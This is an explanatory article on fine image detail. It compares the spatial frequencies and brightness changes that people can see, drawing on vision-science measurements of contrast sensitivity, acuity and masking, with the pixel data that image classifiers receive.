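# Fine image detail: what people can see and what image classifiers use

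## Spatial frequency, contrast and what a classifier receives

Fine image detail is the part of a picture in which brightness changes over short distances, such as the weave of a cloth, the hairs of a coat or the grain that a sensor adds to a dim photograph. People miss some of it because it is too small, too faint or hidden by the texture around it. JPEG, the common file format for photographs, makes files smaller by discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. An image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to a class such as "cat" or "truck", works from the numbers stored for each pixel, so it may use detail that people overlook. If its answers depend on such detail, that affects how easily someone can fool it, how doctors should interpret its output on a scan, how well it distinguishes generated pictures from photographs, and whether a person can check the basis for its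 answers.

Vision scientists and machine-learning researchers both use the term "high frequencies", but they measure frequency in different units, and a frequency that is high in one unit may be quite low in the other.

### An image as a sum of waves

A row of N pixels in a grey picture has brightness values f[0], f[1] and so on. Adding up smooth waves of light and dark reproduces the row exactly if each wave has the right strength and position. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe the Fourier transform as this breakdown of a signal into a weighted sum of sinusoids. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles it completes per unit of distance. For a digital picture, the most convenient unit is the picture's width, so a wave of 3 cycles per image has three light bands and three dark ones from edge to edge.

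The weights come from a formula, here in the form that the University of Michigan's *Lecture 4* gives it:

F[u] = Σ f[n] · [cos(2πun/N) − i · sin(2πun/N)], summed over n from 0 to N − 1

The number u counts the cycles across the row. To find F[u], we multiply each pixel by the wave's height there and add the products. The sum is large when the row and the wave rise and fall together, but the products mostly cancel when the two are unrelated. The sine is the cosine wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and together the two sums give the wave's strength and the position of its crests. The i, the square root of −1, only keeps the two sums separate. F[0] is the total of all the pixels, and so gives the average brightness. In two dimensions each wave also has a direction, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

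The transform loses no information, because the reverse calculation returns the original pixels. In *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, Field (1987) counts 9 sines and 9 cosines for a row of 18 pixels, so the row is still described by 18 numbers.

The fastest alternation a row of pixels can hold is one light pixel followed by one dark pixel, so each cycle takes at least two pixels. This is an instance of the Nyquist limit, which sets the highest frequency at half the sampling rate (Brown University lecture slides, 2020). For an image N pixels wide, the limit is half a cycle per pixel, or N/2 cycles per image. A wave above the limit can't be distinguished from a slower one. In a row of 8 pixels, for example, a wave of 5 cycles produces exactly the same values as a wave of 3.

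A filter changes the strengths of the waves before adding them up again. A low-pass filter keeps the low-frequency waves, so the picture looks out of focus. A high-pass filter keeps the high-frequency waves, which removes the broad areas of light and shade and leaves thin outlines and texture on flat grey. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) use the plainest version of this split in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They transform each colour channel and draw a circle of radius r around zero frequency. The waves inside the circle form one image, the waves outside it form another, and the two images add up to the original. With r = 12, the split falls at 12 cycles per image.

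A cut-off this sharp tends to leave faint ripples beside edges, which a gradual one avoids. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, use filters whose strength tails off smoothly, and they define the cut-off as the frequency at which half of the amplitude gets through. They low-pass one photograph, high-pass another and add the two. In one example, the same image looks like a tiger at reading distance and a cheetah from a few metres away.

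All this is a way of describing images, not a theory of how the brain works. Field had already written in 1987 that the idea that the visual cortex performs a Fourier transform of the whole scene was no longer seriously considered. Ordinary classifiers do not compute a Fourier transform either.

### Contrast, and why fine detail has so little of it

Contrast is the size of a brightness difference relative to the average brightness around it. For stripes, the usual measure is

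(L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min)

where L is luminance, the amount of light. Stripes that alternate between 110 and 90 units have a contrast of 20/200, or 0.1. For a small spot on a large even background, one divides the difference by the luminance of the background instead, and for a whole photograph many researchers take the standard deviation of the pixel values. The reason for working with ratios is that a step of 20 units stands out on a dim surface and hardly shows on a very bright one.

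The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is proportional to the summed power of all the waves above zero frequency, where a wave's power is the square of its amplitude. We can therefore measure how much of a picture's contrast comes from coarse structure and how much from fine detail. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) illustrates that large structures such as tree trunks put power into low frequencies, while leaves put it into high ones.

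Field measured this in six photographs of landscapes in England and Greece, each 256 by 256 pixels, chosen to contain no buildings or roads. In all six, amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is spatial frequency, and power therefore fell as 1/f². A wave of 100 cycles per image had about a tenth of the amplitude of a wave of 10 cycles and a hundredth of its power. Six pictures are a small sample, but later work supports the finding. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001), a review of the later literature, gives power exponents typically near 2, and *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports 2.0 ± 0.1 for patches of a natural scene. Field named exceptions, including a field of grass and the night sky.

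The reason for this pattern is less settled. One common explanation is that scenes have no preferred scale, so their statistics stay the same as a viewer moves closer or further away. Others point to edges, which have a 1/f² spectrum of their own, or to the spread of object sizes, the explanation that *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) adopts. Another is occlusion, the way near things hide far ones. But occlusion can hardly be the only cause. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) mentions that mammograms also follow a power law, usually a steeper one, although X-rays pass through tissue and one structure does not fully hide another.

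Each high-frequency wave holds little energy, but there are many such waves. Going up one octave, which doubles the frequency, cuts the power per wave to a quarter. The higher octave also holds four times as many waves, because it is twice as wide and has room at each frequency for twice as many waves in different directions, so its total energy is the same. Field found this roughly equal energy per octave in his photographs. The waves above a fixed cutoff near the pixel limit still hold little of the total energy. In a 32 by 32 pixel picture that followed the 1/f² law strictly, the waves beyond 12 cycles per image would make up more than half of all the waves but hold only about a tenth of the energy.

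Weak waves can still carry a good deal of structure. Simoncelli and Olshausen show this with two pictures. One is random noise with the falling spectrum of a natural scene, and it has no edges or contours. The other is a real photograph after "whitening", which brings all frequencies to equal strength and so greatly amplifies the fine ones. Its lines, edges and contours are still obvious. The spectrum gives the amount of contrast at each frequency but not how the waves line up, which is what forms an object.

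### What a classifier receives

A trained image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes an array of pixel values and outputs a score for each class. Its developers start with random parameters and a collection of pictures that people have labelled. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Wang and colleagues write this as a search for the parameters θ that minimise l(f(x; θ), y), where x is the image, y its label, f the network and l the loss. The formula does not account for whether a person could see the patterns that reduce the loss.

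The images a classifier receives can be small. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. Wang and colleagues scale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1. Many larger classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers.

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, across this array. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds up the results. The sums form a new array, which the next layer processes in the same way. A grid with a positive weight beside a negative one responds to the difference between neighbouring pixels, so it acts as a small high-pass filter. A grid of equal weights averages the pixels, which makes it a low-pass filter. Training determines which kinds of filter the network has.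 Later layers combine these results over larger and larger areas.

A vision transformer instead begins by cutting the picture into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and using learned weights to turn each patch's pixel values into a list of numbers. Later layers update each patch's list using information from all the other patches. The weights in the first step cover every pixel of a patch, so this step can preserve fine detail too.

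The lens of a person's eye blurs an image a little before it reaches a finite number of receptors, and the person views the screen from some distance. A classifier of either design receives pixel values with no lens, receptors or viewing distance involved. If two neighbouring pixels differ by one level out of 256, they differ by 1/255 in the scaled array, and a large weight can magnify that difference as readily as any other.

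A classifier, however, receives only the image file, so any detail that the camera blurred or that software removed when shrinking the picture to 224 pixels is also unavailable to it. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* attributes the shape of the spectrum at the highest frequencies to camera calibration, optical blur and later processing, regardless of what the patch shows, so some of the finest detail in a photograph is information about the camera.

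### From cycles per image to cycles per degree

For a person, what counts is how large the pattern is at the eye. Vision scientists therefore count cycles per degree of visual angle (cpd). A degree is about the width of one centimetre at a distance of 57 centimetres. The conversion is a single division:

cycles per degree = cycles per image ÷ width of the image in degrees

Dividing the number of pixels across the picture by the picture's width in degrees of visual angle gives pixels per degree (ppd). The finest pattern the display can show has half that many cycles per degree.

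Suppose now that a viewer looks at a CIFAR-10 picture three centimetres wide from 57 centimetres away, so that it spans 3 degrees. The split at 12 cycles per image falls at 12/3 = 4 cpd. That is coarse for the eye, close to the frequency at which people are most sensitive. The picture's own limit, 16 cycles per image, is only 5.3 cpd. A picture of 224 pixels at the same width reaches 112 cycles per image, or about 37 cpd, which really is fine. The result depends heavily on the width:

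| Frequency | Cycles per image | At 1 degree wide | At 3 degrees wide | At 10 degrees wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split in a 32-pixel image | 12 | 12 cpd | 4 cpd | 1.2 cpd |
| Limit of a 32-pixel image | 16 | 16 cpd | 5.3 cpd | 1.6 cpd |
| Limit of a 224-pixel image | 112 | 112 cpd | 37 cpd | 11 cpd |

The viewer of the small picture would have to stand more than five metres away for the 12-cycle split to reach 37 cpd.

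Detail that is "high frequency" for a network is therefore not necessarily fine for a person. Twelve cycles is three quarters of the highest frequency a 32-pixel image can hold and about a tenth of the highest a 224-pixel image can hold, and neither fraction depends on human vision. Wang and colleagues describe the detail above their split as almost imperceptible to people, and one of their arguments assumes that people perceive only the part of the image below it. That may be fair for a tiny thumbnail. When the image spans 3 degrees, the detail is large enough to resolve. If viewers still don't notice it, the more likely reasons are that it is faint or that stronger patterns hide it.

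### Not seen, not used, not understood

Discussions of such detail often run together three different claims about people.

The simplest explanation is that people do not see the detail. Neither effort nor instruction will help someone at the back of a café read the small print on the menu board, but moving closer will. Oliva and colleagues produced this effect deliberately, with text that is readable from less than a metre away but unreadable from about two metres. A claim that people cannot see a detail always needs to include the display, the viewing distance and the time allowed.

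People also see a great deal that they do not use. Someone reading a novel sees the typeface on every page but doesn't need it to follow the story, and may not know afterwards whether the letters had serifs. The serifs were still visible, since she could have reported them if asked beforehand. Laboratory cases are often less clear-cut. In experiments that Oliva and colleagues recount, viewers saw hybrid pictures for a fraction of a second. They named the coarse scene after 30 milliseconds and the fine one after 150, and were unaware that there had been two. When Schyns and Oliva showed hybrid faces for 50 milliseconds, people used the coarse face to judge emotion but used both scales equally often to judge gender. The eye could resolve both pictures, and the task affected which one people used. But the viewers also did not notice the other picture, so these results lie somewhere between "not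 used" and "not seen".

People can also see a detail, and even look at it closely, without knowing why it matters. A driver may notice that his exhaust smoke is bluish and describe the colour accurately, but not know that blue smoke usually means the engine is burning oil. A mechanic could explain this in one sentence, whereas seeing the smoke more sharply would not help.

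## How fine a detail the eye can resolve

The stripes on a shirt blend into plain grey when the wearer is far enough away. Light from the stripes still reaches the viewer, so the detail is lost in the eye and the brain, in several stages.

### From the pupil to the brain

Light spreads slightly as it passes through the pupil. Because of this spreading, or diffraction, even a perfect lens would turn a point of light into a small disc, and there is a highest frequency that can get through:

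cut-off in cycles per degree = (pupil diameter ÷ wavelength) × π/180

*Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings* (Campbell and Robson, 1968) gives a cut-off of 78 cycles per degree (cpd) for a pupil of 2.5 millimetres and green light of 560 nanometres. Finer patterns do not appear in the image on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, however strong their contrast. Coarser patterns do appear, but they lose more contrast the closer they are to the cut-off. A wider pupil raises the cut-off but also admits light through the outer parts of the lens, which focus less accurately. *Resolution limit of the eye* (Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, 2025) also lists scattered light and focus errors as optical causes of blur.

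In daylight, the retina then samples the blurred image with cones, receptors that are packed most closely in the fovea, the small area at the centre of gaze. Witten, Lukyanova and Harmening (2024), in *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola*, imaged the cones of living eyes and found about 13,000 per square degree where participants viewed a target. At that density, the rows of cones are about 29 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Each light-dark cycle needs two rows of cones, just as it would need two rows of pixels, so the sampling limit is about 62 cpd. A finer pattern produces the same signals as some coarser one, so a viewer may notice the pattern but misjudge the width or direction of its stripes. But in everyday viewing, blur has already removed most detail this fine.

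Ganglion cells carry signals out of the retina. At the very centre of gaze, each cone has its own chain of cells, which Witten and colleagues call a private line, so this step loses no resolution there. Further out, one ganglion cell pools the signals of many cones, which averages away any pattern finer than the patch of retina the cell covers. Many ganglion cells also subtract the light around that patch from the light at its middle. This weakens their response to broad, even areas, which is one reason people are less sensitive to very coarse patterns, as they are to very fine ones.

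In the brain, the remaining signals pass through more filters, each of which responds to a limited range of frequencies. The random activity of nerve cells adds noise, which hides any pattern that is too weak after the earlier stages.

### Measuring contrast sensitivity

Vision scientists measure the combined effect of all these stages with gratings, patterns of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. Campbell and Robson showed gratings on a cathode-ray tube with an average luminance of 500 candelas per square metre (cd/m²), about that of a bright computer monitor. The stripes came and went every two seconds while the average luminance stayed the same, so the observer could not detect them from a change in overall brightness. The observer adjusted the contrast until the stripes were barely detectable, repeated this five or ten times, and then moved to the next spatial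 frequency. Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of the contrast at this threshold, so someone who can just detect a contrast of 0.5 per cent has a sensitivity of 200. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) plots sensitivity against spatial frequency.

On a screen 2 degrees wide, sensitivity peaked at 4 cpd and fell on both sides. A screen 10 degrees wide gave much higher sensitivity below 3 cpd, so part of the smaller screen's fall at low frequencies came from showing too few stripes. The fall at high frequencies was steep. The two authors were the only observers, each looking with one eye through an artificial pupil, so their curves are precise but don't show how much people differ. *Beauty and the beholder* also puts the average peak near 4 cpd, with individual peaks from 2 to 6 cpd.

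One of their experiments shows how steep the fall is. A grating with hard-edged stripes is the sum of a sine wave at the same frequency and weaker waves at odd multiples of it (three times, five times and so on). The main wave is 4/π, or 1.27, times as strong as a sine grating of equal contrast. Above about 0.8 cpd, observers were more sensitive to hard-edged gratings by just this factor (1.28 in one set of measurements), so the finer waves contributed nothing to detection. Observers could tell a hard-edged grating from a sine grating only when the wave at three times the frequency reached its own threshold. For stripes of 8 cpd, that took about 40 times the contrast needed to detect the stripes at all, so a viewer can see stripes quite easily without being able to tell whether their edges are sharp. The extra wave lies at 24 cpd and is a third as strong as the main wave, so the threshold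 at 24 cpd must be about 13 times the threshold at 8 cpd.

The same measurements led Campbell and Robson to propose that vision works through separate channels, each tuned to its own band of frequencies. If a single broad filter had handled all frequencies, the finer waves should have affected detection more than they did. Each channel covers a range of frequencies and a limited area, so the proposal does not imply that vision performs a Fourier transform of the whole scene.

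Textbooks often illustrate the CSF with the Campbell-Robson chart, which shows stripes that change in fineness from left to right and in contrast from bottom to top. The boundary where the stripes fade out looks like an inverted U and can be mistaken for the viewer's own sensitivity curve. Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021) compared the two in 170 adults and children and found that they are not the same.

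### How the curve changes with viewing conditions

Dim light lowers the whole contrast sensitivity curve and moves its peak towards coarser patterns. In *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) tested people at average luminances from 0.02 to 7,000 cd/m². At the dimmest level, people needed a black-white contrast of about 13 per cent to detect a pattern even at their most sensitive frequency, and the curve was close to that of a low-pass filter. This threshold fell to about 2 per cent at 200 cd/m², where the peak was near 1.6 cpd, and rose again to about 4 per cent at 7,000 cd/m². The researchers suspected that the dark room had kept people's eyes from adapting to such a bright screen, but lighting the surroundings made no systematic difference.

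Campbell and Robson found that sensitivity peaked at 4 cycles per degree (cpd), but Wuerger and colleagues found a much lower peak, probably because of the size of their patterns. They showed the same number of stripes at every frequency, so the patches shrank from about 4 degrees across at 0.5 cpd to a third of a degree at 6 cpd. People are less sensitive to smaller patches, which would have lowered their sensitivity to the fine patterns.

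The sensitivity curve has a different shape for gratings whose stripes differ in colour but not in luminance. In the main experiment, sensitivity to red-green and yellow-violet gratings was highest for the coarsest pattern and fell as the stripes became finer, as with a low-pass filter. Tests down to 0.125 cycles per degree gave no clear sign of the drop in sensitivity that black-white patterns show at low frequencies.

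Sensitivity falls with distance from the centre of gaze. *Population receptive field (pRF) measurements of chromatic responses in human visual cortex* reports thresholds for five people at 2 and 8 degrees from the centre. All three kinds of pattern were harder to detect at 8 degrees, and sensitivity fell most for the red-green ones.

Viewing time matters most for fine patterns. In *Sustained and Transient Mechanisms in Human Vision*, Legge (1978) showed gratings to two practised observers for between 18 milliseconds and 3 seconds. At 0.375 and 0.75 cpd, thresholds stopped falling after about a tenth of a second. At 1.5 cpd and above, they kept falling until about one second. Legge's fitted lines imply that lengthening the exposure from 18 milliseconds to one second lowers the threshold about threefold at 0.375 cpd and about eightfold at 12 cpd. The peak in sensitivity at middle frequencies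 therefore grows with viewing time and moves towards finer patterns. In a very brief glimpse, little of the peak remains and vision comes close to a low-pass filter.

Real viewing mixes all these conditions. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 sets of measurements into one model because no single experiment had covered every condition. It left out a well-known set in which eye tracking had held the image still on the retina, because the results differed too much from those of ordinary viewing. The paper also lists further influences, including age, glare, viewing distance and the use of one eye or two.

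### The limit for a screen

Finer patterns need more contrast to be seen, and the finest pattern a person can see is the one that needs the strongest contrast available. This limit determines how many pixels are worth having on a screen. The usual figure has been 60 pixels per degree (ppd), which comes from the eye chart. Letters on the 20/20 line are 5 arcminutes tall, with strokes 1 arcminute wide (an arcminute is 1/60 of a degree), so one pixel per stroke gives 60 ppd, or 30 cycles per degree (cpd). But 20/20 is a standard for normal sight, and young people with healthy eyes usually do better.

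Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk measured the limit directly. An electronic display shows patterns exactly only at its own resolution or at whole-number fractions of it. At any resolution in between, software has to recalculate the pixels, which alters the frequencies being tested. So they put a 27-inch 4K monitor on a 1.6-metre motorised track and moved it towards or away from the viewer, which changed the number of pixels per degree smoothly without any recalculation. Wertheim had used the same idea in 1894 with wire gratings.

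Eighteen people aged 13 to 46 took part, most of them students or members of the laboratory. Each trial had two intervals, and the participant had to pick the one that contained a patch of the finest stripes the display could show at the resolution being tested. Bursts of random noise before and after each interval kept the change on the screen from giving the answer away. A computer chose the next resolution based on the answers so far, and measuring one person's threshold for one kind of pattern took 30 to 50 trials. Participants viewed patterns at the centre of gaze and at 10 and 20 degrees from it.

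| Pattern | Limit at the centre of gaze | Same limit in cycles per degree | Fall between the centre and 10 degrees | Implied limit at 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-white | 94 ppd | 47 cpd | 2.3-fold | about 41 ppd |
| Red-green | 89 ppd | 44.5 cpd | 4.9-fold | about 18 ppd |
| Yellow-violet | 53 ppd | 26.5 cpd | 4.8-fold | about 11 ppd |

The average for black-white patterns is more than 50% higher than the old figure of 60 ppd. It is also well above the 65 ppd of a 2024 iPad Pro held 35 centimetres away, which Apple sells as a "Retina" display. The stripes in the test had nearly full contrast, but text often has contrast just as high. Twelve of the participants also compared sharp text with a coarser version, and their limits were close to those for stripes.

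To describe the fall towards the edge of vision, Ashraf and colleagues fitted a model in which the logarithm of sensitivity decreases in a straight line with spatial frequency, and decreases faster the further the pattern lies from the centre of gaze. At a fixed contrast, the finest visible frequency ρ at an angle of e degrees from the centre is then

ρ(e) = ρ(0) / (1 + k·e)

The constant k describes how quickly resolution falls with distance from the centre. A 2.3-fold drop at 10 degrees implies a k of about 0.13, so black-white resolution halves by about 8 degrees. For the two colour directions, k is nearly 0.4 and resolution halves within 3 degrees. The formula gives 26 ppd for black-white patterns at 20 degrees, not far from the 22 ppd that Ashraf and colleagues report for the median person.

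People differ widely around these averages. At the centre of gaze some individuals reached 120 ppd, and at 20 degrees the 95th percentile was 35 ppd, compared with a median of 22. A designer who wants a screen to look perfect to nearly everyone has to aim above the average. According to the model, a Full HD television has to be at least six screen heights away, or about 113 ppd, before 95 per cent of viewers stop noticing the limits of its resolution. The sample was small and mostly young, so the percentiles describe a group with better eyesight than the general population.

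The red-green figure needs more caution than the black-white one. People vary slightly in which red and which green look equally bright to them. Ashraf and colleagues deliberately used the same colours for everyone, so some participants may have seen faint light and dark stripes as well as coloured ones. Wuerger and colleagues did the same, and at 4 and 6 cpd their participants were more sensitive to the colour patterns than a pure colour mechanism should have allowed. They suspected unintended brightness differences, which can also arise because the eye's lens focuses different colours at different depths. If the same happens at 40 cpd, 89 ppd overstates the resolution of colour vision itself, but it is still a sound guide to what a display needs and a reason to doubt the common practice of storing colour at half resolution.

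### Finer than the cones

People reach 47 cpd on a good screen, which is below the 62 cpd that the spacing of the cones allows, probably because of blur. Witten and colleagues removed most of the blur with adaptive optics, which measures how each eye distorts light and cancels the distortion. Sixteen participants saw a small letter E for half a second and said which of four ways it pointed, while the instrument filmed the cones the letter fell on.

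On average, the participants still succeeded when the strokes of the letter were 24.1 arcseconds wide, two fifths of the stroke width on the 20/20 line. One stroke and one gap of that width make a cycle of 48 arcseconds, or 75 cpd. People with denser cones could read smaller letters, and cone density accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in acuity in dominant eyes. In the main tests, which used infrared light of 788 nanometres, the strokes at threshold were on average 18 per cent narrower than the spacing between rows of cones in the participant's own eye. At 840 nanometres, to which the cones respond more weakly, thresholds were 7 per cent finer than that spacing in dominant eyes and 2 per cent coarser in the others.

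The cone limit assumes that the eye holds still, but the eye is always moving. Between quick jumps it drifts, which slides the image across the cones, so each cone's signal changes over time and carries information about more than one point of the image. Witten and colleagues found that 49 per cent of drifts brought the letter towards the area where the cones are densest, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. But this raised the density of cones under the letter by only about 3 per cent, and people who drifted less had better acuity on average. The evidence that drift causes the extra resolution is mostly correlational. The experiment had no condition that held the letter still on the retina, so it could not show how much of the extra resolution comes from drift and how much from later processing in the brain.

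In some tasks, the spacing of the cones hardly limits what people can see. People can tell that two line segments are out of alignment when the offset is only a few arcseconds, about a tenth of the spacing between cones. Vision scientists call this hyperacuity. It works because the optics of the eye spread a thin line over several cones, and the relative strengths of their responses show where the middle of the line is. If three neighbouring cones, at positions −1, 0 and 1, respond with strengths 1, 3 and 1, the weighted average of the positions is 0. If the line shifts a little and the responses become 1, 3 and 2, the average moves to (−1 + 2)/6, a sixth of a cone spacing or about 5 arcseconds. The same blur makes it harder to tell two close lines from one, and a viewer could not do so if the lines were only 5 arcseconds apart.

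The eye's resolution limit is about 30 cycles per degree (cpd) for the 20/20 line, 47 cpd for noticing stripes on a screen, and 75 cpd for reading a letter through corrected optics. People can also see an offset of a few arcseconds between two lines. Noticing stripes is easier than naming their direction, because a pattern too fine for the retina to sample properly can still be visible in distorted form. Anyone who claims that a detail is too fine to see therefore has to specify the task, display, viewing distance and viewing time.

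### What zooming in does

Enlarging a picture m times divides all its frequencies, in cycles per degree, by m, and moving m times closer has nearly the same effect. Bringing the sliding monitor from 270 centimetres to 110 made every stripe cover an angle at the eye about two and a half times as wide, without changing the image file.

Suppose a phone shows a photograph at 120 ppd. Its finest pattern is at 60 cpd, which is beyond the average limit. At double the size, the pattern is at 30 cpd, and most people can see it if its contrast is strong. At eight times the original size, it is at 7.5 cpd, where much weaker contrast is enough. A resolution limit is therefore a poor guide to what people could find in the same file if they had time to zoom in.

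Enlargement can also make coarse detail harder to see. The same eightfold zoom moves a gentle shading from 2 cpd to 0.25 cpd, where people are less sensitive to it, and puts most of the picture outside the fovea or off the screen. Software that enlarges by repeating pixels as square blocks adds hard edges that were not in the photograph. Smoother methods avoid the blocks, but no ordinary enlargement restores detail that the file does not contain.

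Zooming also leaves contrast unchanged, so it cannot reveal a difference between neighbouring shades that is too small for a person to detect at any size.

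## How small a change in brightness people notice

Lighting a candle transforms a dark room but makes almost no difference in sunshine, although it adds the same amount of light to both. What matters to the eye is roughly how large a change is relative to the light already there. Weber's law puts this as

ΔI = kI

where I is the starting intensity, ΔI is the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change a person can detect, and k is a constant, the Weber fraction. RIT's *Weber's Law*, a university course page, gives a simple case. If a background of 2 units needs an extra 0.2 before anyone sees the difference, a background of 5 units needs an extra 0.5, and k is 0.1 for both.

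According to *Light and Dark Adaptation*, a chapter of the online retina textbook Webvision, k is 0.02 to 0.03 for cones. This means that in daylight a patch has to be 2 or 3 per cent brighter than its surroundings before people notice it. For rods, the receptors used at night, k is 0.14. For cones that respond mainly to blue light, it is about 0.09.

### Measuring a just-noticeable difference

The classic method uses a spot of light on an even background. The experimenter raises the luminance of the spot until the observer detects it, then repeats this on brighter and darker backgrounds. If Weber's law holds, a plot of the thresholds against background luminance is a straight line with slope k.

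The same person will notice a weak spot on one trial and miss it on the next, so "detects" needs a definition. Legge and Foley (1980), in *Contrast masking in human vision*, had observers pick which of two intervals contained the test pattern, as Ashraf and colleagues did in their screen test. Someone who sees nothing will still be right half the time by guessing. A computer made the pattern fainter after three correct answers and stronger after one wrong answer. The contrast settles where a step down is as likely as a step up, which happens when p³ = 1/2, where p is the chance of a correct answer. Their threshold is therefore the contrast at which the observer is right about 79 per cent of the time.

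A different rule would give a different threshold for the same observer. Engineers often define the JND more simply. *Active Image Indexing* (2022), for example, defines it as the largest change that people cannot perceive. But an observer in Legge and Foley's experiment would still do better than guessing with a pattern slightly below threshold. A change just under a published JND is hard to see, but some viewers will see it some of the time.

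### Where the law fails

Light arrives in photons, and their number varies at random. A background that delivers 100 photons on average typically varies by about 10, or 10 per cent, while one that delivers 10,000 varies by about 100, or 1 per cent. In dim light the spot has to stand out from this variation, so the threshold grows with the square root of the background. In near darkness the retina's own noise sets the limit, and the threshold hardly depends on the background. Weber's law applies only in brighter light, and even there the thresholds of rods rise somewhat more slowly than the law predicts, according to Webvision. At the top of their range, rods saturate and stop responding to further increases.

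The size of the target matters too. According to Webvision, Barlow found in 1958 that the square-root rule holds even at daylight levels for small, brief spots, while large, long-lasting spots come close to Weber's law. The value of k for a large patch therefore does not apply to fine detail. The contrast sensitivity function shows that stripes near the eye's resolution limit need almost full contrast to be seen. But Legge and Foley's observers could detect stripes of 2 cpd at a contrast of only 0.3 per cent. The bright bars were then about 0.6 per cent brighter than the dark ones, compared with the 2 or 3 per cent needed for a patch.

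One can also apply the law to contrast, by asking how much contrast a person must add to a pattern before it looks different. The law fails for very faint patterns. A blank screen has zero contrast, so the law wrongly predicts that the threshold there is zero and that people can see any pattern, however faint.

### A change of eight levels

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, but they are not proportional to light. Most image files follow the sRGB standard. Except for the very darkest levels, it gives the light from a pixel at level v, as a share of the screen's maximum, as

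light = ((v/255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

Adding 8 levels then has these effects:

| Change in level | Light before | Light after | Increase in light | Multiple of a 2–3% Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 to 136 | 21.6% | 24.6% | 14% | about 5 to 7 |
| 240 to 248 | 87.1% | 93.9% | 8% | about 3 to 4 |

Dividing 8 by each starting level gives 6 per cent and 3 per cent, less than half the real increases in light. The brighter pixel gains more than twice as much light as the darker one, but its change is less noticeable because it started with four times as much.

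Perturbations computed to mislead classifiers are commonly limited to eight levels, and researchers often describe them as imperceptible. People would see the difference at either level on a large even patch beside an unchanged one. If they miss a change of this size in a photograph, it is probably because the pattern is too fine or the photograph's texture hides it.

A pattern can be invisible simply because it is too fine. Pixels that alternate between levels 120 and 136 form stripes with a contrast of about 13 per cent. These stripes would be obvious at 4 cycles per degree (cpd), near the peak of human sensitivity. On a screen seen at 94 pixels per degree, the same pixel values produce stripes at 47 cpd, where the average person needs nearly full contrast to see stripes, so they blend into even grey.

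### How one pattern hides another

Masking occurs when a pattern is harder to see because it lies on top of a similar one. Legge and Foley measured it with two gratings, which are patterns of stripes, both vertical. Three practised observers looked at a screen with an average luminance of 200 candelas per square metre. Each trial had two intervals, each lasting a fifth of a second. Both contained a background grating, the masker, and one also contained a test grating of 2 cpd. The masker's contrast ranged from 0.05 to 51.2 per cent and its frequency from 1 to 4 cpd.

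On a blank screen the threshold was about 0.3 per cent. With a masker of the same frequency and 0.4 per cent contrast, it was about two and a half times lower, so a faint background pattern helped people to detect the test. Stronger maskers did the opposite. From about 3 per cent upwards, the thresholds followed

C_t = [s(f) × C]^0.62

where C_t is the threshold, C is the masker's contrast (both as fractions) and s(f) is a constant for each masker frequency. For a masker of 2 cpd, s is 0.0152. The formula then puts the threshold at about 2 per cent for a masker of 12.8 per cent, and at about 5 per cent for one of 51.2 per cent, some 17 times the threshold on a blank screen. A strong masker of 4 cpd gave thresholds about half as high, and one of 1 cpd about a third as high. The help from a faint masker was much more selective and had largely gone when the two frequencies differed by half an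 octave.

With an exponent of 0.62, doubling the masker's contrast raises the threshold by 54 per cent, not the 100 per cent that Weber's law predicts. Some other laboratories had found results closer to Weber's law, and Legge and Foley did not establish why.

To explain both the help and the hindrance, they proposed that a detector in the visual system turns contrast r into a response

F = 45 × r^2.4 / (r² + 0.0075²)

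and that random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to it. To notice the test pattern, an observer needs the response to rise by about as much as the noise varies. Going from zero contrast to 0.38 per cent raises the response by one unit. Starting from 0.4 per cent, another 0.17 per cent is enough, because the curve has become steeper. Starting from 50 per cent, it takes another 3.7 per cent, because the curve has flattened. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* explains why the formula needs both a steepening and a flattening part: with added noise, no single power of contrast fits the thresholds over the whole range.

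These results come from only three observers, but *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?* reports the same dipping curve for five others, though the dip was small for one of them at 6 cpd. The numbers are harder to extend to photographs, whose textures mix many frequencies and directions. Taken literally, they suggest that regular texture would not hide an eight-level change made of coarse stripes, because the stripes' 13 per cent contrast is well above the 5 per cent threshold on the strongest masker. A random pattern of the same size is easier to hide because it spreads its contrast over many waves, most of them fine, so each band of frequencies holds only a small part.

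How well a texture hides added detail also depends on its arrangement. *A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation* (Wu, Shi and Lin, 2019) compares a picture of regular slanting bars with one of random noise. The bars have more contrast, but the noise hides added detail better. Wu and colleagues suggest that the brain can predict a regular pattern and so notices departures from it. They may be right, but the noise may instead hide detail better because it contains more frequencies and directions, and two pictures aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

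### Thresholds for a whole image

Engineers who compress photographs or hide watermarks in them need to estimate the smallest change in brightness that people would notice at every point. One family of models calculates this threshold for each pixel, in pixel levels, from the brightness and texture around it.

For an even area at mid-grey or brighter, a widely used formula in the survey by Wu and colleagues is

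brightness threshold = 3 + (3/128) × (B − 127)

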